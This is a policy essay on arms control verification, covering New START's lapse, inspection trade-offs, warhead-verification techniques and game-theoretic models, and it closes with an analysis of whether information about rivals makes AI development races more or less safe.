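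Part of this growth occurs because each estimate drops two early years and adds two later ones, when the Pentagon plans to buy more new weapons. The total rose by about 24 percent between the first two estimates, while inspectors were at work, and by 19 to 28 percent between later ones. If losing the inspections made American forces more expensive, the effect is too small to see in these estimates.

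Any effect of verification on spending would be hard to see, because most of the money has little to do with how many warheads Russia has. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. That includes $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces, $309 billion to modernize weapons and their delivery systems, $79 billion for command, communications and warning, $72 billion for laboratories and factories, and $129 billion in case the programs cost more than planned.

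Reuters' Landay notes that even this total leaves out the full cost overrun on Sentinel, the missile meant to replace Minuteman III. Sentinel's price rose from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*. Knowing more about Russia would not have prevented this increase, which would pay for 700 years of inspections at the hypothetical price above.

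Defenders of New START answer that missiles and submarines wear out whatever the rival does, and that without the treaty the United States might have replaced them with a larger force. Nobody can rule that out. Gottemoeller measures success by the fall in American and Russian deployed warheads, from about 12,000 on each side to 1,550 in thirty years. Negotiation contributed to that reduction, but so did the collapse of the Soviet Union and cuts that each government made on its own.

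China is a harder case for the argument. It had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026, according to figures from the Swedish institute SIPRI cited in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). China never accepted New START's limits or inspections. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

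That is a good reason to want China in a treaty, but a weaker reason to give up information about Russia. Suppose American planners think they need 700 to 1,300 warheads to deter Russia and another 200 to 600 to deter China. A worst-case planner buys 1,900. If inspections show that 1,000 are enough for Russia, the total falls to 1,600, even though China remains as secretive as before. Gottemoeller makes a similar argument in her testimony. She accepts that the United States must plan for the "worst case" of a Chinese rush to 1,500 warheads by 2035, but asks why it should have to prepare for a sudden Russian increase at the same time.

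Russia's record on other treaties also counts against relying on its declarations. Gottemoeller, who oversaw the State Department's compliance reports for nearly eight years, acknowledges constant Russian cheating on nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. American sensors detected the test of a missile that violated the INF Treaty. This accurate information led to more spending, because the United States left the treaty in 2019 and by the following year was developing a conventional missile in the range the treaty had banned.

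Verified information can also raise spending in the example. Suppose the chances of a low, middle and high threat are 5, 91 and 4 percent. An expected-utility planner buys M, the medium force, for 10. With perfect information, the planner spends an average of 10.15. The budget rises slightly, but the total expected cost falls from 18 to 10.15 because the country no longer risks meeting a high threat with a medium force. Verified bad news is still worth having, but it doesn't fulfil a politician's promise that inspections will save money. Wohlstetter's figures suggest that better information could also have raised spending in the 1960s, since more accurate forecasts of Soviet launchers would usually have been higher.

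Treaties can also add to spending. In the statement that supported New START, Chilton called for modernizing all three parts of the nuclear force and described a set of spending increases as essential, most notably 13 percent more for the agency that maintains and builds warheads. Chilton argued that working factories would allow a smaller stockpile, because the country could make new warheads when needed instead of storing so many spares. That is a sensible hedge, but if a government has to promise new weapons to win votes for a treaty, the cost of any it would not otherwise have bought reduces the treaty's savings.

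### Inspections before limits

In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (March 2026), Albertson proposed separating New START's inspections and information sharing from its numerical limits, and concentrating on the former in a new, legally binding treaty with Russia. Albertson blames Moscow and Beijing for most of the collapse of arms control, but also criticizes arms controllers for tying their proposals to disarmament and for failing to build a strong voice in the armed services or the Defense Department. Albertson wants a more practical approach, and describes defense officials as integral to substantive proposals that serve a near-term security goal.

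Inspections without a limit on warheads would suit an administration that wants to be free to add more against China. Russia could see how many the United States added, and the United States could see how Russia responded. The savings would depend on what Russia did. Suppose Russia could add up to 1,000 warheads but adds 300, and the United States matches whatever it thinks Russia has added. A worst-case American planner would add 1,000 without any information, but 300 with good inspections. Under a limit that both sides kept and could verify, neither would add any.

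Exchanging information without limiting forces therefore saves most, but not all, of the money in this example. It also gives Moscow less reason to sign, because Russia would open its bases without getting any restraint on American forces in return. In September 2025 Putin offered the reverse, a year of limits without verification. Gottemoeller wanted Washington to accept the offer and press Russia to restore inspections and data exchanges before the treaty ran out, so that both sides would at least begin the next period with recent figures.

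### The months since February 2026

The treaty's expiry in February only partly tests Chilton's prediction. Inspections had stopped almost six years earlier, so the expiry mainly ended the limits. Ten months is also a short time in nuclear procurement.

The American military has mostly announced that it is ready to expand. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force can do both if the government directs it to, though the time and cost of the missile work are unclear. Il Giornale explains that 30 of the 76 B-52 bombers carry only conventional weapons because of the treaty, and that converting them back takes fairly modest changes to wiring and switches. Albon (2024) had already reported a price for converting some of the bombers in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*.

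All of this began before the treaty expired. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* quotes General Thomas Bussiere as saying beforehand that his forces were "ready and prepared" to add capacity on land-based missiles and bombers. The United States had also kept about 1,930 warheads in storage, more than it had deployed, as insurance against technical failures and political surprises. It paid for that reserve throughout the treaty's life.

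The Navy could also act cheaply by reopening the four missile tubes it closed on each Ohio-class submarine to comply with New START. In October, Howard (2026), a naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes out of 24 per boat in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*. Howard worries more about the replacement fleet. Twelve Columbia-class submarines will have 192 tubes, 43 percent fewer than the 336 built into the 14 Ohios. The United States set that reduction in motion years ago, and the end of the treaty has not reversed it.

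The larger programs also predate the expiry. In April, Robert Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear deterrence policy, told Congress that the Pentagon would sustain Minuteman III until Sentinel was ready and keep its existing low-yield submarine warhead in service. The Cipher Brief reports that a decision on full-scale development of Sentinel is expected by the end of 2026, after a restructuring that began in 2024. Sentinel's delays may keep Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The Navy is extending the lives of several Ohio-class submarines because their replacements are late, according to Defense Daily's *CNO Details New Ohio SSBN Extension Strategy*. Defense Daily also reports that a House committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would cap the warhead agency's spending at $32 billion.

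Officials mainly cite China when they explain why they might need more. According to Joint Base San Antonio's account of testimony by Kadlec, the main reason is that the arsenal must now deter China and Russia together, and the end of New START is an additional factor. This fits Chilton's prediction only loosely. American planners are preparing for a worst case, but it largely concerns China, and they never had treaty data on China to lose.

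The lack of an early rise in spending does not refute Chilton either. Officials draw up budgets a year or more ahead, and the budget office expected most of the cost of any large expansion to come decades later. If uncertainty about Russia does raise spending, the increase should appear first in cheap steps, such as loading more warheads onto missiles and buying satellite time, and much later in orders for submarines.

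Diplomacy has not replaced the lost information. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal under which Russia and the United States would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. When the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not talking about arms control.

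On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, in southern China, for the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. The joint session lasted about an hour and a half, including time for interpreting, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and made no arms control commitments.

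Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. These measures could lower the chance of a war by mistake, but force planners would not learn from them how many warheads each country had. China still insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts before it accepts limits of its own. RTVE reports that the day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon, and that any talks would have to cover everything affecting strategic stability, including new military technologies.

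In early December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kimball wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of the freeze. Checking the warhead pledge would again depend on knowing what is inside closed silos and submarine tubes, which no inspector has examined in Russia or the United States since 2020, or ever in China.

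## Why states refuse the access that would reassure their rivals

Governments, including some with no forbidden weapons to hide, have usually refused inspections, even though inspectors cost very little compared with missiles and a government that means to keep an agreement should want its rival to know it. Access that proves compliance can also reveal military weaknesses. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

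### Two tests for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond at a cost, by attacking, building weapons of its own or imposing sanctions. The two are also bargaining over something they both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each period. If the first state arms successfully, it can demand a larger share. The second can offer it a larger share now in return for not arming, and withdraw the offer if it catches the first state cheating. Such a deal can work without inspections if, and only if,

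δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*.

- δ is what a unit received next period is worth today.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded, using only its own satellites and spies.
- *k* is the cost of an attempt.
- *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, compared with having no deal. It is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for not arming.
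- *G* is the gain from arming successfully: how much better off the first state would be than if its rival had caught and punished it.

The left side is the reward the first state risks by cheating. It loses the reward if the attempt fails and its rival notices, or if the attempt succeeds, because it will then reveal its new weapons to demand more. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

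Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a value of 1 in every period adds up to 10. Without a deal the two states go to war, which leaves the second with 8 and the first with 1 and destroys the remaining 1, so *S* is 1. An attempt to arm uses up 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of success. If success would raise the first state's value from 1 to 5, *G* is 4 and the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.26, so the chance of detection must be at least 21 percent. If success would raise it to 9, *G* is 8, the right side rises to 0.62, and the chance of detection must be at least 65 percent. By the same reasoning, Coe and Vaynman expect that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none.

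If a rival's satellites and spies detect only 30 percent of a state's attempts to arm, the state can raise that figure by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could admit enough of them for the rival to detect every attempt immediately. The rival would then be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the arms race.

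But inspectors may also reveal where the first state keeps its reserves or how its air defenses work, which would make an attack more attractive to the second. The deal holds only if each side prefers it to the best it could get by breaking it. In the example, expelling the inspectors and starting to arm would be worth about 1.3 to the first state if success is worth 5, and about 1.7 if success is worth 9. The two states have only 10 units to share, so attacking can be worth no more than about 8.7 to the second state in the first case, or 8.3 in the second. Attacking was worth 8 before the inspectors arrived. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating raised that to 8.5, the deal would survive only in the first case. A more decisive weapon therefore makes a deal harder in two ways, because it requires closer inspection and reduces how much else the inspectors can learn before the deal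 collapses.

In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the first state in their model stays closed to protect itself in case of war, even though everyone knows it is arming. A planner who treats a refusal as proof of hidden weapons may therefore be wrong, because the state may be refusing out of fear of attack.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

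To test the model, Coe and Vaynman searched government records for what officials believed at the time. They asked whether each side thought it could detect cheating on its own and, if not, whether the necessary inspections seemed dangerous. They then compared the answers with the agreements states made.

| Weapons under discussion | Could rivals check alone? | Did inspections seem dangerous? | Result |
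|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programs, 1991–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting deal |
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same years | No | Yes | No deal |
| US and Soviet missiles, 1964 | No | Yes | No deal |
| US and Soviet missile launchers, 1972 | Yes | Not needed | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No deal |
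| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less | Ban with inspections |

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

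Iraq had reasons to turn inspectors away besides the risk their visits posed to the regime. It concealed most of its biological program for years after the 1991 war, and it planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, which permanent inspectors would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they conclude that, without the risk to the regime, Iraq would have had no grounds for refusing inspectors, however intrusive. The case also departs from the model, in which both sides know what inspections would expose. The Americans mostly did not realize how dangerous the inspections were to Saddam, which made a bad bargaining problem worse.

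Between the world wars, Britain could track foreign battleships without inspectors because they took years to build, mostly in the open. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country could call up conscripts or convert an airliner factory. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely and believed the results. But Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might stop believing it. Openness can therefore harm a state by weakening a friend's confidence in it, whereas the danger in the model comes from the inspecting state.

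The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States publicly proposed inspections to verify a missile freeze, while officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American missile factories. By 1972 the American and Soviet governments could use satellites to count launchers reliably, but not missiles, so they limited launchers.

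The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused the spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, not at random from all failed negotiations, so the sample doesn't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

### Domestic politics and political upheaval

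The usual alternative explanation is domestic politics. American hawks demanded more monitoring than Moscow would accept, and doves could not get a treaty approved over the hawks' objections. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections exposed no secrets, the two governments could have adopted whatever level satisfied the most suspicious hawk. That reply works for hawks who wanted a treaty they could trust, but those who wanted no treaty could always have asked for one more inspection. The United States also sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that the Soviets would refuse, so a government's demands don't reliably show what it thought it needed.

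Some of the comparisons have other explanations too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets well behind in missiles, which was reason enough to reject it. By 1972 they had caught up in numbers, so better satellites were not the only change.

The ban on intermediate-range missiles shows how closely the two explanations are linked. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, warned the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The trade-off still mattered, but political leaders had to decide which secrets the country needed to keep. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise stress that governments can change their minds about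 how much secrecy they need. They add that Soviet leaders had earlier feared openness partly because it might make citizens doubt the system.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) centers on domestic politics. It catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes agreements more likely because it leaves rivals less sure what to expect. An invented example shows why. Suppose a deal with an honest partner is worth 10 to a state, and no deal is worth 0. If the partner cheats, the state loses 10 without inspections and 4 with them. Inspections also take away 1, in money and exposed secrets.

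| Chance that the rival will cheat | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 | 7.6 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | −8 | −3.6 |

A government that is nearly sure its rival will cheat makes no deal. If a new leader takes over and the chance of cheating falls to 50 percent, a deal with inspections becomes worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". The other path to an agreement is "hedging", in which governments that had relied on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and sign a formal agreement with light reporting requirements.

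The book opens in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity meant. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the missile treaty possible. But Gorbachev had also spent two years giving Washington evidence of a change in policy, so it is hard to separate the effect of doubt from that of good news. The same treaty is a leading case for the trade-off theory. The two accounts are compatible, since new leaders can unsettle a rival's expectations and also reassess their own country's secrets, but one treaty cannot show which mattered more.

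### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators often say that verification must be "adequate". That judgment is political as well as technical, as the talks on banning nuclear tests show. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets called compulsory visits espionage.

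In August 1960 the United States was asking for 20 inspections and the Soviets offered three, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections again, but only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Americans had come down to seven by February 1963, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

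Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten are secret tests. Three random inspections have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven have a 53 percent chance, and 20 have a 90 percent chance. If a government gains 1 unit by testing undetected, three inspections will deter it if it would lose more than about 2.7 units by getting caught, and seven will deter it if it would lose more than about 0.9. Seismologists can supply the detection figures, but they can't say how much the Soviet Union would have minded getting caught or how many secret tests the United States could safely have overlooked.

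The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary. According to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, Western governments feared that an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent. It seems unlikely that seven visits a year would have exposed much more than three, so the principle of admitting inspectors probably mattered more to Moscow than the number.

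On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow no inspections. According to the Office of the Historian, the envoys replied that their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no inspections. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It banned only tests that each government could detect on its own, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts, and left underground testing legal.

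### Secrecy as a shield for a small force

A country with few nuclear weapons has more to lose from openness than one with many. Suppose a country hides 40 mobile launchers among 400 shelters, and its rival has 200 warheads that can each destroy one shelter. About 20 launchers would survive an attack if the rival didn't know which shelters were occupied, but if it did, it could destroy all 40 with 40 warheads. A country with 400 launchers filling all 400 shelters would keep 200 either way, so it gains nothing by hiding them.

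A state can have reason to hide even its total number of launchers. Suppose a first strike would destroy half of them on average. A rival that thinks there may be 120 must expect up to 60 to survive, but once it learns that there are 40, it expects only 20. Uncertainty about the total leads the rival's planners to buy more weapons, but it also makes them less confident that a first strike would succeed.

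The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues that China, as a much weaker nuclear power, put the survival of its arsenal and maximum secrecy ahead of reassuring others, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* In his account, it also saw arms control as a way for stronger countries to trick or restrict it. Official statements are less direct. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says transparency should be voluntary, should take account of each country's security, and is most useful when it concerns "intentions and policies". China's main example is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This offers very little reassurance to American force planners, who plan against capabilities because intentions can change.

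In October 2026, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that involving China in disarmament talks would be neither fair nor reasonable because its forces were on an entirely different scale. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian.

American officials have mostly replied by pointing to China's build-up rather than disputing that secrecy protects a small force. On the morning of the November summit, Trump said China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he also said the Chinese had offered to stop if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. American officials have separately accused China of resuming nuclear tests.

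China's growing arsenal weakens the case for secrecy, since a larger force depends less on hiding. Wu partly agrees, and expects the expansion to force China to take risk reduction more seriously. Americans can also argue that China could declare how many warheads it has without giving their locations. A declared total would reveal much less than a list of bases, though as the launcher example shows, it would still take away some of a small force's protection. It would also help American planners, who now have to guess how many of China's new silos are loaded.

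Not every American analyst would welcome sudden openness from China. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, suggests that if China dropped its secrecy, it might be moving away from a defensive posture, presumably because it no longer needed to hide. China also has reasons other than secrecy for staying out of talks. It declined to continue a dialogue with the United States that began in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In November 2026 Xi's published statement left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a sign of flexibility, but it does not commit China to anything.

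### What inspectors can examine safely

How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. They have to look more closely when military equipment is hard to tell from civilian equipment, and a close look reveals more about other military and industrial activities when the technology is used widely in both.

By the 1970s, long-range missiles were easy to recognize and could be monitored without exposing many other secrets. They sat in silos, looked different from space rockets and had few other uses. Warships are also easy to recognize, but inspectors in a shipyard would see many other secrets, so naval treaties relied on each side's own intelligence.

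The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and satellites cannot show which it is doing. Inspectors therefore have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor secrets, but they could tolerate that commercial risk, and West Germany later accepted international inspections.

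Limits on anti-satellite weapons are hard to verify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to limit these weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could disclose too much. Poor relations also made agreement harder, but the same governments reached agreement on missiles during those years. Data centres that train advanced AI raise similar difficulties.

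These categories are only a rough guide. Governments banned biological weapons even though these depend on equipment found in ordinary laboratories, but the ban included no inspections. After the Cold War, the United States opposed adding inspections, mainly to protect its biodefense program.

### Showing less

Negotiators can try to limit what inspectors learn by accident through managed access, in which the hosts admit inspectors but control where they go and what they see, for example by covering equipment or fixing the route. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". This became known as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let inspectors into even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. Officials then realized that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to American plants working on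 stealth technology.

The final Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let American inspectors wait outside one Soviet missile factory. The factory made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. The two missiles' second stages had different dimensions, so the Americans used an X-ray scanner to check the second stage of each missile through its closed canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner had recorded images several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

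Managed access always leaves something out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included such access.

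An information barrier lets inspectors check whether an object is a nuclear warhead without seeing the measurements, which could reveal its design. A detector measures the object's radiation, but a computer shows the inspectors only a green or a red light. The hosts have to be sure that the machine does not store the data, a requirement that *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls demonstrable control. Meeting it can be awkward for the inspecting side, which may have to reveal how its own sensors work. The inspectors also have to be sure that the hosts have not rigged the machine to show green.

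Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. They let inspectors confirm that two objects are the same without learning what either is like. In a simplified version, a genuine warhead lets 300 particles through to a detector. The hosts secretly load two detectors with 700 counts each. The inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind a warhead they know to be genuine and which goes behind the object they are testing. If both objects are genuine, both detectors read 1,000, and the inspectors never learn the figure of 300. A fake that lets 450 particles through would bring the reading to 1,150. The hosts could load one detector with 550 counts to hide this, but there would be only an even chance that it ended up behind the fake. After ten rounds, their chance of not being caught would be about 1 in 1,000.

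The inspectors still need one warhead that they know is genuine, perhaps taken at random from a deployed missile. The proof also cannot account for warheads in places they never visit. It protects a weapon's design, but a country with a small force worries more about revealing where its weapons are.

A government could also give its rival a list of all its launchers' locations, with each entry encrypted separately. The rival would choose a few entries each year, the government would unlock only those, and inspectors would visit the sites. A country with 40 launchers that unlocked two entries a year would expose 5 percent of its force at a time, and could move those launchers afterwards. But its rival would still learn the total number of launchers, and could read the whole list if it ever broke the encryption.

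Governments could also give the access to a third party, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and let it report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret. American intelligence infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so a government that the United States treats as an enemy has good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

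## Whether knowing a rival's progress calms an AI race

Accurate information about a rival's progress can make an AI race more dangerous. A missile planner who learns that a rival has fewer missiles than feared can buy fewer. Developers of advanced AI, however, compete mainly to build it first, and each can go faster by doing less to make its system safe. A developer that discovers a rival close behind may drop some of its safety work, and both could suffer if the system then goes wrong.

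The worst case for AI planners is usually that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI could confer such an advantage, but believing that it could changes what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how Washington should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental work. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

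Officials and AI lab leaders reason similarly. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, favors slowing down but wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's essay and describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Maximin planners also have trouble knowing when to stop, because someone can always imagine a secret Chinese advantage that would wipe out the lead, however large it is.

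### How far behind is China?

The best current estimates put China's top AI models six to seven months behind America's. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a similar estimate from the research group Epoch AI. It adds that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, harder.

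Other measures give very different results. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index that Tom's Hardware cites, and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. The index's tests had recently changed in a way that hurt Chinese models' scores. A small difference in scores can also represent months of work if a test is nearly too easy for both sides. All these comparisons cover only released models, so, like photographs of a closed silo, they don't show what a laboratory is keeping inside.

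The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American work. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' fewer models to learn from. American companies could also give up some computing power and keep most of their advantage. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. If each step in capability takes a doubling, that is a four-step advantage, and giving up half the American total would still leave three steps. The argument depends on how much Chinese companies copy, which several of them dispute, but it is a good reason not to assume that every month of American caution shortens the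 lead by a month.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of AI teams that skimp on safety to win a race.

1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first.
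4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is enmity. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. Suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/2. Winning is worth *s*, so the expected gain is *sd*/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *d* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *d*/2. The gain exceeds the loss only if *s* is above 1, which is impossible, so both teams choose full safety. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

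If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has less to lose by reducing safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. In this example, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both capabilities are public, the leader looks at the gap between them. It can afford a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, because at any higher level the other team would gain by undercutting it. The average risk rises to 42 percent. The formulas give these results for other values:

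| µ | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are private, the risk is high only if both teams are weak. When they are public, it is high whenever the teams are close. Both situations become less common as µ grows, but the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile, learning about the rival makes them safer. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that danger increases the more teams know, but under their own formulas this is true only for some parameter values. Knowing nothing is never the riskiest condition in the model, but developers cannot choose it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to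 that condition because nobody knew which approach would work, but developers in 2026 know much more.

### Learning that the race is close

Suppose again that *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and that two laboratories have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.7. The more capable laboratory wins, with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

Now both laboratories learn both numbers. The weaker one sees that it would win if it cut its safety to just under 0.65, and it prefers a 65 percent chance of success to losing. The stronger laboratory cuts its own safety to stay ahead, and the weaker one cuts again. This continues until the weaker laboratory has no safety left and its score is 1.4. The stronger one can stay level only by reducing its safety to 0.1, so its chance of success has fallen from 75 to 10 percent, and the weaker laboratory has gained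 nothing.

| Weaker laboratory's capability | Gap | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 0% |

Information helps here if the gap turns out to be more than 0.75 and does harm if it is less, but an inspector cannot know which applies before looking.

### When luck matters

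In that model, the higher score always wins. Research usually involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave a team with a lead the following chance of winning:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

When *m*, called decisiveness, is low, even a weak team may win by luck. As *m* grows very large, the model turns into the earlier one, in which the leader is certain to win.

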